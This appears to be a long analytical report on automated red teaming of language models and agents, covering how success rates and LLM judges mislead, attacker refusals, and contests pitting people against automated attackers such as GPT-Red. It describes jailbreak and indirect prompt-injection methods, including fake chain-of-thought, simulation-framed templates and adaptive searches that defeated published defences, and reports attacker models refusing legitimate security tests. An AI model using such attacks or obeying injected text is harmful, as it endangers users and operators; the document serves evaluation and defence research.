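Dreadnode reported that 85% of attacks succeeded. An "attack" is one run of one method against one goal, with about eleven trials on average. According to Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard* page, the success rate is the number of attacks graded low, medium, high or critical, divided by the number of all attacks. The "low" grade starts at a score of 0.3, which the same page describes as "minimal compliance".

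The study also sorted the 674 attacks into 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. Jailbreaks and partial successes add up to 421, but the 85% success rate is based on 573 successes. The platform therefore also classed at least 152 of those 573 attacks as refusals.

| What counts as a success | Attacks | Share of 674 |
|---|---|---|
| Any grade from "low" upwards | 573 | 85.0% |
| Jailbreak or partial success | 421 | 62.5% |
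| Jailbreak only | 401 | 59.5% |

Strands Agents' toolkit for testing agents, documented in *Scoring attacks*, has the same default threshold of 0.3. The low threshold is meant to show testers near-misses, but Strands Agents warns that the resulting rate includes partial engagement, and suggests 0.7 for counting only substantial compromise.

Dreadnode also uses the term in more than one way. Its *Assessments* defines the success rate as the share of trials that achieved the goal. The study's breakdown by method gives 100% for Crescendo, 100% for GAP and 96% for TAP. These figures cannot average 85%, so they must be shares of something other than the 674 attacks, possibly goals.

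Even on the strictest count, Llama Scout failed often, including against undisguised attacks. Attacks with no transform succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 75% for encoded prompts. In one run, the model wrote a phone script that would send voters to the wrong polling place. In another, it wrote a job advertisement in gendered language. Both scored 1.0, although the phone script is far more dangerous.

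The human operator still chooses the goals and interprets the findings. The operator can reclassify a finding, change its severity and record a reason, and the platform then recalculates the success rate. The same score might be rated critical for a model that gives medical advice and medium for a creative-writing tool. People also decide which faults to fix and which risks to accept. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the study, told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform the agent at social engineering that depends on context and at finding new kinds of exploit. Dreadnode has not formally compared the agent with skilled people.

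### One model as attacker and judge

A single model from Moonshot AI's Kimi family wrote the attacks on Llama Scout and judged the replies. Help Net Security identifies it as Kimi 2.5, but the study's configuration lists Kimi K2. The software uses the attacking model as the judge by default, according to Dreadnode's command reference, *AI Red Teaming*. The attacking model in turn defaults to the target, so if an operator names only the target, that model attacks itself and judges its own replies.

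The attacker and judge run separately, so they cannot coordinate, but they could make the same errors about what counts as success. If Kimi classifies vague, useless instructions as dangerous, the attacker will keep steering towards such replies and the judge will keep accepting them. Dreadnode acknowledges that model judges can overestimate severity or misclassify a reply, but it gives no measured error rate for this study.

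Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured such errors in *What Counts as Attack Success?* by applying eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. A human annotator had found 48 successful attacks among them.

| Judge | Missed, of 48 successes | Wrongly flagged, of 992 other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
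| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 35 | 45 |

Many of these errors arise because the judge measures something slightly different from what the tester wants to know. The phrase list counts any reply that does not refuse as a successful attack, even an obvious joke. The moderation filter processes the reply without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for most of its misses. A model that received explicit criteria and had to answer yes or no matched the human labels best. Those labels came from one person, so they are useful for comparison but not definitive.

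A judge can also be right most of the time and still miss almost every success. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight model judges the same 900 replies and the same marking scheme. The share they marked compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, the small model Llama 3.1 8B recorded no compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of replies because most were plain refusals. The marking scheme listed fiction as a possible sign of evasion, and the small judges often marked a harmful answer as evasive because it was inside a story. A tester can easily catch this failure by printing how often the judge used each label.

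Stronger judges make mistakes too. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against safeguards for a bank's language models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. They picked out 274 recorded successes in which the judge's explanation suggested that it had credited the wrong thing. One author checked them by hand and found that none had achieved the assigned goal. The target had misbehaved in some other way, and the judge had counted that as a success. Because Liu and colleagues selected suspicious cases, the 274 don't show how common the error is.

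Some judges do well. Two people checked 100 of the judge's verdicts for *RedDarwin* (2026) and agreed with 95 and 96 of them. They put the success rate at 42% and 45%, against the judge's 47%. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), the best of three judges had an estimated false-positive rate of about 12% and missed about 15% of violations.

### Why rare successes make a good judge look bad

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attacks and 20 truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the real successes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

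- real successes flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- failures flagged: 0.05 × 980 = 49
- reported successes: 18 + 49 = 67

The reported success rate would be 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, and 49 of the 67 reported successes, or 73%, would be false. Yet the judge would be right about 949 of the 1,000 replies, which is about as accurate as the judge in *RedDarwin*. Most of the reported successes would be false because so few attacks succeed. If 500 of the 1,000 attacks had succeeded, the same judge would have reported 475 successes, only 25 of them false.

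Wan and colleagues' data come close to this example. Llama Guard 3 caught 45 of the 48 real successes and wrongly flagged only 2% of the other replies, but 20 of its 65 reported successes, or 31%, were false. This share grows as targets become more robust. If 0.05% of attacks succeed, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of failed attacks reports about twice as many false successes as real ones.

The analysis so far treats the 1,000 attacks as fixed. An attacker that searches for a high score makes false successes more likely, because each extra try is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. The formula for independent attempts applies to these mistakes too. An attack on Llama Scout takes about eleven tries on average. If the judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless replies as successful attacks, eleven tries give a 43% chance of at least one false success, even if the target never fails. Twenty-five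 tries give a 72% chance.

The independence assumption probably makes an adaptive attacker's results look better than they are. Such an attacker rewrites the prompts that scored well, so once it finds a kind of reply that the judge wrongly accepts, it will tend to produce more like it. These mistakes stay in the results because, as *REPRO* (2026) explains, the search never re-examines a reply that the judge has accepted.

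*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in practice. One of its attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after correcting for the judge's false alarms.

The same thing happened during the development of Rainbow Teaming, the method that fills a grid with attacks. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the first version kept whichever prompts a classifier rated most likely to have produced an unsafe reply. The search found prompts that fooled the classifier instead of breaking the target. Samvelyan and colleagues then switched to a judge that compares two replies, which was harder to fool. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a trained attacker raised its score through repetition, which exploited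 a known bias of language models and revealed nothing useful about the defence under test.

### Checking the judge

When an attack's goal is an action, a program can often check whether the action happened. If an injection is meant to make an assistant delete a calendar entry, the program can look in the calendar, so a persuasive reply from the assistant can't affect the result. This works best for attacks on agents. If a jailbreak only produces text, a person or program still has to judge whether the text is harmful.

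A program can also check the wrong thing, as OpenAI found when its check for banned symbols counted Chinese characters. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem. In one task, their attacker had to get a given piece of personal data past a detector, and it could have succeeded by leaving the data out. They therefore had to check that the data was present, but attackers disguise such data with odd characters and spacing. One check turned the prompt into an image, read the text back and looked for a match. It rejected 19% of the prompts that contained the data and accepted 5% of those that did not.

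**Adding judges** helps when the judges make different mistakes, but in *A Coin Flip for Safety* they often made the same ones. People labelled more than 6,000 replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and four other judges did little better than chance at telling which of these were successful attacks and which had been wrongly flagged. Averaging several judges' scores did not fix this, and for some kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong. The result shows that judges are unreliable on the replies that a second opinion is supposed to settle. It can't be read as an error rate of about half for all replies, because the sample leaves out the easy refusals.

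Disagreement among the judges was a better guide to real successes than agreement. Wan and colleagues' eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies, unanimously accepted 10, and split on the other 112. Those 112 contained 39 of the 48 real successes, so a person who read them could have found most of the successes. A tester who counted only unanimous acceptances would have found at most nine.

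**Human review** is the usual final check, and its value depends on which replies people read. In the worked example, a reviewer who read all 67 reported successes could strike out the 49 false ones. The two successes the judge missed would be among the 933 unflagged replies, and a random sample of 100 would probably contain neither. If the judge flags nothing, there are no reported successes to review. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the judge found no defects but people confirmed 23.

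Reviewers can disagree or lack the knowledge they need. Pairs of annotators in Bin Safi's study gave the same label to 85% of replies in one set and 79% in another. Wan and colleagues note that a reviewer who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

A reviewed sample can also correct the overall rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the formula, which comes from the statistics of imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the true rate θ as

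θ = (p + s − 1) / (s + c − 1)

where p is the rate the judge reports, c is the share of real successes it catches and s is the share of failures it correctly rejects. In the example, p is 0.067, c is 0.90 and s is 0.95, so θ = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which recovers the true 20 in 1,000.

The corrected count depends heavily on the measured error rates. If the false-alarm rate in the sample had been 6% instead of 5%, the formula would have given about 8 successes instead of 20. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. The formula also assumes that the judge errs as often in the test as it did on the sample. An attacker that has searched for the judge's weak spots breaks that assumption, so the reviewed sample has to come from the attacker's final results. Even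 with such a sample, the formula corrects only the total and can't identify which successes are false.

### When the attacking model refuses

Dheekonda told Help Net Security that Dreadnode's orchestrating agent sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because the underlying model interprets the operator's goal as harmful. This happens most with topics such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Dreadnode therefore used Kimi to attack Llama Scout. When the interview appeared, full tests on those weapons and on child safety were unfinished.

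Some attacker models refuse to write attacks far more often than others. In early experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found a refusal rate of 25% for an attacker based on Llama 3.1 8B and no such refusals from Qwen models. Some caution is reasonable, since a model usually can't verify that the operator has permission to test the target. But *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) treats the refusal of legitimate security work as a failure, and criticises benchmarks that count every refusal as a good result.

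These refusals also distort the success rate. Suppose a test has 100 goals, ten of them about biological weapons, and the attacker refuses those ten. If the software records them as attacks that the target resisted, the target gets credit for the attacker's refusals. Strands Agents avoids this. If the attacker declines its role before anything goes wrong, the software records the attack as an error and leaves it out of the success rate. The rate then covers only the other 90 goals, and a reader who sees just the percentage won't know that the most dangerous category is missing. Testers can make the gap visible by publishing the refusals for each category, as *CoP* (2025) did after putting 400 harmful requests to its attacking agent, which ran on Grok-2.

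*CoP* also had to get around its own agent's refusals. Its software first turns the harmful request into a basic jailbreak prompt, and only then asks the agent to improve it. Beutel and colleagues used a model without ordinary safety training, which fewer testers can get. *ADVERSA* trained its own attacker from a Llama model, but it still sometimes refused or drifted from its goal. Testers can also choose a widely available model that refuses less, as Dreadnode did, though the model that refuses least may not be the best attacker or judge.

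### Publishing what the attacks produced

Dreadnode published some of Llama Scout's harmful replies word for word, including malicious code and steps for a chemical synthesis. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he "had not coordinated disclosure with Meta prior to publication" and had not checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks. Security researchers commonly tell a product's owner about a fault and give them time to fix it before publishing. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the weaknesses GPT-Red found in Vendy.

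Dheekonda's defence is that the attack techniques were already public and the work was meant to raise awareness. Llama Scout's weights are also public, so Meta could not have fixed the copies people had already downloaded. But advance notice would have let Meta warn the companies that use the model, or add filters where it runs the model itself.

Other researchers need access to the replies to check the judge's verdicts, but that doesn't require printing dangerous material in a paper. Wan and colleagues, whose data also include harmful replies, plan to release theirs for research use with a content warning.

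## Human and automated attackers on the same targets

A year before it presented its agent, Dreadnode published data on people who attacked the same targets, some by hand and some with software. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on Crucible, a free website where Dreadnode hosts hacking challenges. In a typical challenge, a language model guards a secret and the participant has to extract it. Participants could type into a chat window or send prompts from their own programs, for which Dreadnode supplied sample code.

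Participants who automated their attacks succeeded in 69.5% of participant-challenge pairs, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Each pair counts as one success whether the participant solved the challenge on the first try or the 600th. Across all participants, just under 2% of attempts succeeded.

"Automated" here covers anything from a brute-force script to a program that revised its prompts based on the replies. The study is therefore evidence about automation in general more than about AI agents.

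### Who automated on Crucible

Participants chose whether to automate, and they automated in only about 5% of pairs. People who wrote a program for a challenge probably knew more about coding, and cared more about solving the challenge, than people who typed a few prompts and left. The median participant made 18 attempts in total, while the most active made 37,698.

Dreadnode also had to guess which sessions were automated. It labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and most sessions with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models to sort the less obvious ones. The classifier relied most on the number of requests. The labels therefore partly measure persistence, so someone who gave up after three tries counts as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones.

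In 187 of the 347 automated pairs, the participant had also worked on the challenge by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. The study counts both as automated, even though the participant may have typed the winning prompt in a mixed case.

The choice of challenges could also have distorted the result. Automation was rare on most of them, but 85% of participants used it on one called "popcorn". Mulla and colleagues warn that people have more reason to automate when a challenge is hard. Their success rates for each challenge allow a rough check. If the participants who automated had succeeded at the manual rate on every challenge they tried, they would have solved about 48% of them, almost exactly what manual participants achieved overall. So the choice of challenges explains little of the gap. The people, their persistence and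 the software could each explain part of the rest, but the data don't show how much each contributed.

People who solved a challenge by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. This comparison favours manual work, because nobody writes a program for a challenge they have already solved. One person got a model to reveal its secret on the twelfth attempt by disguising the request as a riddle. An automated session on the "popcorn" challenge took 614 attempts to extract a protected table, most of them small variations on a database query.

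Dreadnode has a stake in the finding. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presented the agent that attacked Llama Scout, and Pearce and Landers also worked on the Crucible study.

### Twelve defences, three kinds of automated attack and a crowd

People did better in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the test in which adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published defences. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations chose the automated attack they expected to work best against each defence:

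- A search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target per scenario.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trained a model on the results of its own attempts, which it made in sessions of five.
- A gradient attack used the target's internal calculations to find effective strings of text. The researchers tried it on only one defence.

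They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants planted text in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, which encouraged contestants to keep refining an attack after it had worked.

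| Defence | How it works | Automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the text | Over 95% | 265 successful attacks |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% | 178 successful attacks |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% and 96% | No contest |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on attacks | 100% each | No contest |
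| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% | No separate count |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | About 90% or more each | Hundreds of successes across all the filters |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% | Included with the other filters |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden instruction to detect tampering | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | No contest |
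| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence | 69 successful attacks |

The human column shows the number of successful attacks, while most of the automated figures are shares of scenarios, so the two can't be compared directly. The automated figures also depend on the model behind the defence. The search broke Spotlighting in 99% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 47% on GPT-5 Mini.

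The researchers compared the search with the contestants on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. The contestants broke all 29, and the search broke 69% with its 800 queries.

For the human figure, however, a scenario counted as broken if any contestant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. If a hundred people each have an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. The automated search ran only once per scenario, although its results varied a great deal between runs. It often stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several fresh starts might have helped it more than a longer run.

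Individual contestants' results were much closer to those of the automated search. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two contestants. Most submissions failed. On the MELON challenge, at most 2.4% succeeded against any one model. The researchers caution that contestants ranged from experts to beginners and put different amounts of effort into each scenario.

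The search also had information that contestants lacked. When it attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each try, which showed whether a new draft was less suspicious than the last. Against MELON, giving the search details of how the defence worked raised its success rate from 76% to 95%. The researchers therefore recommend that companies give their human testers full details of any defence.

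### GPT-Red against the contestants of 2025

The automated search in that comparison used a general-purpose model with instructions. The result was reversed when OpenAI reran another human contest with GPT-Red, a model it had trained specifically to attack. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes as partners. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models.

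Each of the 41 scenarios began with an agent partway through a task, such as sorting email, repairing code or using a web page. Contestants could insert text at one point in the material the agent was about to read. They saw the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They could test a draft on the agent, read its reply and revise it before submitting it for judging. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the action and hid it from the user in its final reply. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

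About 3% of the contestants' attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their success rate was much higher when counted by scenario. Excluding four scenarios from a pilot round, they broke all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 of the 37 on Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI's figure of 13% for people is higher than the success rate per attempt against any model in the contest, but it looks too low to be the share of scenarios that at least one contestant broke. Dziemian and colleagues later assembled a collection of successful attacks, taking at most nine for each scenario and model. The collection has 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, so contestants must have broken that model in at least 13 of the full 41 scenarios, or 32%.

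Wallace and colleagues say their scenarios came with human-written attacks, which they removed so that GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red could write new ones. OpenAI most likely got the 13% by running the stored human attacks on GPT-5.1 and counting how many worked. The announcement describes the human attacks as attacks on GPT-5.1. But if they came from the general collection, people had written most of them for other models and never had a chance to revise them for this one. The 13% would then measure how well old attacks carry over to GPT-5.1, while the 84% measures how well new attacks worked after GPT-Red had fitted them to that model.

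The rerun also included GPT-5.5, which helps separate the effect of an attacker's skill from the effect of access to the target. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without querying GPT-5.1, it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could test its drafts on GPT-5.1. The model was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the queries, which gave it more tries and let it learn from each one. GPT-Red, which started as GPT-5.5, did better still with the same number of queries, and that difference is the best measure of what its training added.

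The 71-point gap between GPT-Red and the human attackers therefore reflects differences in training, access and number of tries. To compare skill alone, OpenAI would have to let experienced people attack GPT-5.1 with the same tool and as many queries as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues note that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

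### The case for keeping people

In all three comparisons, people set the attacker's goals in advance. Dreadnode wrote the Crucible challenges, AgentDojo supplied its own tasks, and Gray Swan designed its scenarios with the AI companies. The comparisons therefore leave out the choice of goals, which advocates of human testing consider people's most valuable contribution to red teaming.

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's testers welcome automation because it lets them test more of the possible risks, but they consider human judgement crucial. They argue that a language model can recognise hate speech but is less reliable at deciding whether an answer about medicine or chemical weapons is dangerous. Someone who knows a language and its culture may recognise an insult or a political danger that a test designed in English would miss. Some harms also depend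 on how a reply affects the reader. In one exercise, Microsoft examined how a chatbot answered users in distress, whom a polite and accurate reply could still harm.

The argument from expertise is the most likely to weaken, because models keep learning more medicine and chemistry. But this knowledge will not determine how much a company should worry about a hurtful reply compared with a leaked password. Someone has to decide that before an attacker can search for either, and again when the results come in. For example, OpenAI's attackers found self-copying injections only after researchers made self-copying a goal.

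OpenAI still uses human red teamers alongside GPT-Red, its automated attacker. When they announced GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues called human red teaming "a critical part of our safety work", but said it takes too long to design and run and produces too few attacks to train a model on. OpenAI also brings in outside experts for both manual and automated testing.

Outside testers can notice problems that the developer has missed. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute gave it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The institute's testers used manual and automated methods to find universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, and OpenAI used these to improve its monitoring. Because the testers also used automated methods, this example is clearer evidence for the value of independent testing than for the value of human testing.

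The Gray Swan contest is better evidence of human inventiveness. One contestant wrote a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel. With small wording changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But such people are rare. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a contest can depend heavily on whether a few of them take part.

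### Attacks that people missed

Automated attackers, such as OpenAI's Atlas attacker, have also found attacks that human testers had not. On Crucible, only participants who used automation solved the challenges "popcorn" (11 solves) and "deeptweak" (9 solves), although only about 4 people had tried "popcorn" purely by hand and about 17 had tried "deeptweak" that way.

GPT-5.6 resisted all the stored human attacks from the Gray Swan contest, but GPT-Red succeeded in nearly 4% of its attempts against it in a copy of that contest. A company that tested GPT-5.6 only with the human attacks would have missed those failures, though contestants might have found some of them too if they could have revised their attacks.

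It is harder to show that machines invent *kinds* of attack that people don't know. GPT-Red's best-known technique, the fake chain of thought, is not a clear example. Wallace and colleagues say it was new when their attacker found it, and that other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. But people were already using the basic idea in 2025. Dziemian and colleagues found fake reasoning in nearly 14,000 of the contestants' attempts, and it was the most effective of the 27 strategies they identified, succeeding in 4.3% of attempts. GPT-Red may have produced a more elaborate version.

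On a first look, the researchers noticed no completely new strategy in the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* either. It tried encodings, other languages, false system logs and many other disguises, and it still broke most of the defences. A machine can find attacks that people missed because it can try more combinations of known techniques than they have the patience for.

### Human contests in late 2026

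Gray Swan relaunched Arena, its public contest platform, on 20 October 2026 with its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection sponsored $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the prize money in the 2025 contest. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

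Attacking these systems has become harder for amateurs. When Arena opened in 2024, its targets were mostly chatbots, and clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the most resistant within about a day. Its most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent may now require hiding text on a website or posting images to a forum, which takes more technical skill to set up. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. The community still has about 15,000 members on the chat service Discord, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people involved.

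Fredrikson believes that a student with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has challenges for beginners, training certificates and a way for the best contestants to join paid or private testing work. Its rules require a person to operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

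Some developers use the contest alongside automated tests. Reflection, for example, had its Beam model tested in the public contest and with Shade, Gray Swan's own automated attacker (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

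## Repeated runs: how much results vary with the attacker

An AI attacker can get a different result each time it runs, even with the same instructions and target. It samples its moves at random, and each move affects what it sees next, so two runs that start alike can soon diverge. Few tests measure this variation. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) cites a survey of AI hacking studies, most of which reported one to ten runs per model.

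Erdem ran four models 100 times each in March 2026. The target was a server rather than an AI model, and it had three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop with an insecure database, a remote login with a weak password, and a file service that let anyone in and held a list of credentials. A harness gave every model the same instructions, then ran the model's commands and returned the output for up to 25 rounds.

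| Attacking model | All three weaknesses exploited | Two | One | None | Distinct paths in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 2 | 6 | 31 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 38 | 6 | 0 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 36 | 18 | 21 | 69 |

A single run of Qwen was about as likely to end in a complete break-in as in no success at all. Even Gemini, the most reliable of the four, exploited nothing in 8 of its runs, stopping each time after a scan suggested that the server was offline.

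A "path" here is the order in which a run moved through phases such as scouting the server, attacking the web shop and attacking the login. Gemini often repeated a path, but GPT-4o-mini almost never did. GPT-4o-mini also used an average of 24 rounds, compared with Gemini's 16, so its runs had more chances to differ. Its 98 paths all led to the same three weaknesses.

Gemini, the model with the highest success rate, got into the file service in 85 runs but read the leaked credentials in only 2, while GPT-4o-mini read them in 52. A tester who chose Gemini for its reliability would probably have needed dozens of runs to see that leak exploited once. Erdem therefore suggests using a model like Gemini to confirm weaknesses and one like GPT-4o-mini to find more ways in.

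### Failures that had nothing to do with the target

The unsuccessful runs mostly reflect the attackers' behavior and the limits of the test, so they don't show that the server is secure. In 52 runs, Qwen reported that it had finished before it had exploited everything. In another 23, GPT-4o-mini ran out of rounds.

A more misleading failure affected Claude's results. Anthropic's service was overloaded during the test, and the resulting errors cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. Erdem's harness recorded these errors as refusals, and an early draft of the study reported that Claude had refused in 42% of runs. When Erdem checked the logs, every supposed refusal was an overload message. The errors also became more common as the night went on. Claude exploited the web shop in 84% of its first 50 runs but 54% of its last 50, although neither the model nor the server had changed.

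Erdem also found that the harness had not set a temperature for Claude. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks its words. The other three models ran at 0.3, but Claude ran at Anthropic's default of 1.0. Claude's 28 paths are therefore not comparable with the other models' figures, especially as 32 of its runs ended in much the same string of errors.

### What carries over to AI targets

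The success rates themselves don't carry over to tests of AI models. The server's weaknesses were simple, the instructions named the tools to use, and all four attackers are well behind the best models of late 2026. But newer models also vary from run to run. Notebookcheck reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro successfully attacked an intentionally vulnerable book-review app in 3 of 10 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 2 of 10 each. A tester who ran any of these models only once would most likely have seen it fail, and could easily have concluded that it was incapable of the attack.

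Results vary for the same reason when an agent attacks a chatbot, because the agent also samples its moves and builds on the replies. An AI target adds variation of its own, whereas a server usually responds to the same command in the same way. Tests of AI targets therefore probably need more repetition than Erdem's did.

In January 2026, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues measured some of this variation in *Large Empirical Case Study*. Their target was an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, with tools for files, email, web pages and system commands. The attacker was Go-Explore, a search program that saves the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and tries variations from there. It is simpler than an agent that plans its attacks but, like such an agent, it builds on what it has already found.

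Go-Explore needs a rule for deciding whether a situation is new. Bhatt and colleagues compared a simple rule, based only on the tools the target used, with a detailed rule that also uses recent messages and the tools' inputs and outputs. They ran each rule with five random seeds, which are numbers that determine a program's sequence of random choices. The table shows how many suspected attacks, or "findings", each run produced.

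| Seed | Simple rule | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |

The detailed rule looks eight times as good with seed 42, but the two rules tie at seven findings each across the other four seeds combined. A researcher who had run only seed 42 could have published an eightfold improvement that others would fail to reproduce.

Bhatt and colleagues ran nearly all their other comparisons with seed 42 alone, which weakens several of their conclusions. For example, they report that giving the search extra rewards for promising behaviour cut its findings from 16 to 1, and they advise against such rewards. But with other seeds, the same set-up without extra rewards produced only 0 to 4 findings, so most of the fall could be luck. They list the single seed as a limitation.

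Most findings were also false alarms. In one configuration, Go-Explore reported 26 findings, but only 5 were real attacks. Bhatt and colleagues counted an attack as real if the target read planted instructions, took a dangerous action immediately afterwards, and completed it. In all five, the target wrote something it should not have. For the lucky set-up, the study again lists 16 findings in another experiment with the same rule and seed, and none was a real attack. Judge error can therefore add to the variation between runs, because a run that looks lucky may only have set off more false alarms.

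### The same model in a different harness

Lasso Security, which sells agentic red teaming, tested how much results depend on the harness, the software around the attacking model (TechTalks, *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security*, 2026). It ran five attacking models in two harnesses, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The targets were simulated applications in finance, law, healthcare, customer support and education. In each of 20 missions, the attacker had to extract the target's hidden instructions, obtain sensitive information or get the target to produce harmful content. Each of the ten combinations of model and harness attempted every mission five times, for a total of 1,000 runs.

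*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the two harnesses, deepagents and the Claude Agent SDK, did about equally well when averaged over all the models, but that results for some models differed between them. Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same success rate in both. Kimi K2.6 succeeded about 24% of the time in deepagents and about 1% in the Claude Agent SDK. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar totals in both, but it was much better at extracting hidden instructions in one harness and at getting harmful content in the other.

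Kimi's result came from a compatibility fault. The Claude Agent SDK communicates in Anthropic's format, so Lasso needed a translation layer to run other companies' models in it. According to TechTalks, Kimi averaged 14.3 turns per attack in deepagents but only 1.0 through the translation layer, which left it almost no chance to revise an attack. The result is therefore little evidence of which harness is better designed. But a tester who saw only the 1% would probably have concluded that the targets had resisted Kimi.

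DeepSeek's result is better evidence that a harness can change how a model attacks, because DeepSeek used all 20 turns in both harnesses. In deepagents, more than 7,000 characters of general guidance follow the tester's instructions. The Claude Agent SDK puts the tester's instructions after one short line and moves most of the guidance into its tool descriptions. Lasso's explanation is that models tend to neglect material buried in a long text, so the goal had less influence in deepagents. This is plausible, but the harnesses differ in other ways too, and Lasso did not run a test that changed only the position of the instructions.

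The harness also affected which attacks got through a content filter. All the models ran on Microsoft's Azure service, which screened their requests. On four missions, it blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks when the model ran in deepagents, but none when it ran in the Claude Agent SDK. Like the attacking model's refusals, these blocked attacks are not evidence that the target resisted.

Underhill says the harness can matter as much as the model. Lasso's data support this for Kimi but not for Claude Sonnet 5, and two harnesses are too few for a general estimate. Outside red teaming, *How good is your harness?* (2026) statistically separates the effects of harness and model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for AI agents. It finds that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others.

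### Two attackers and a refund bot

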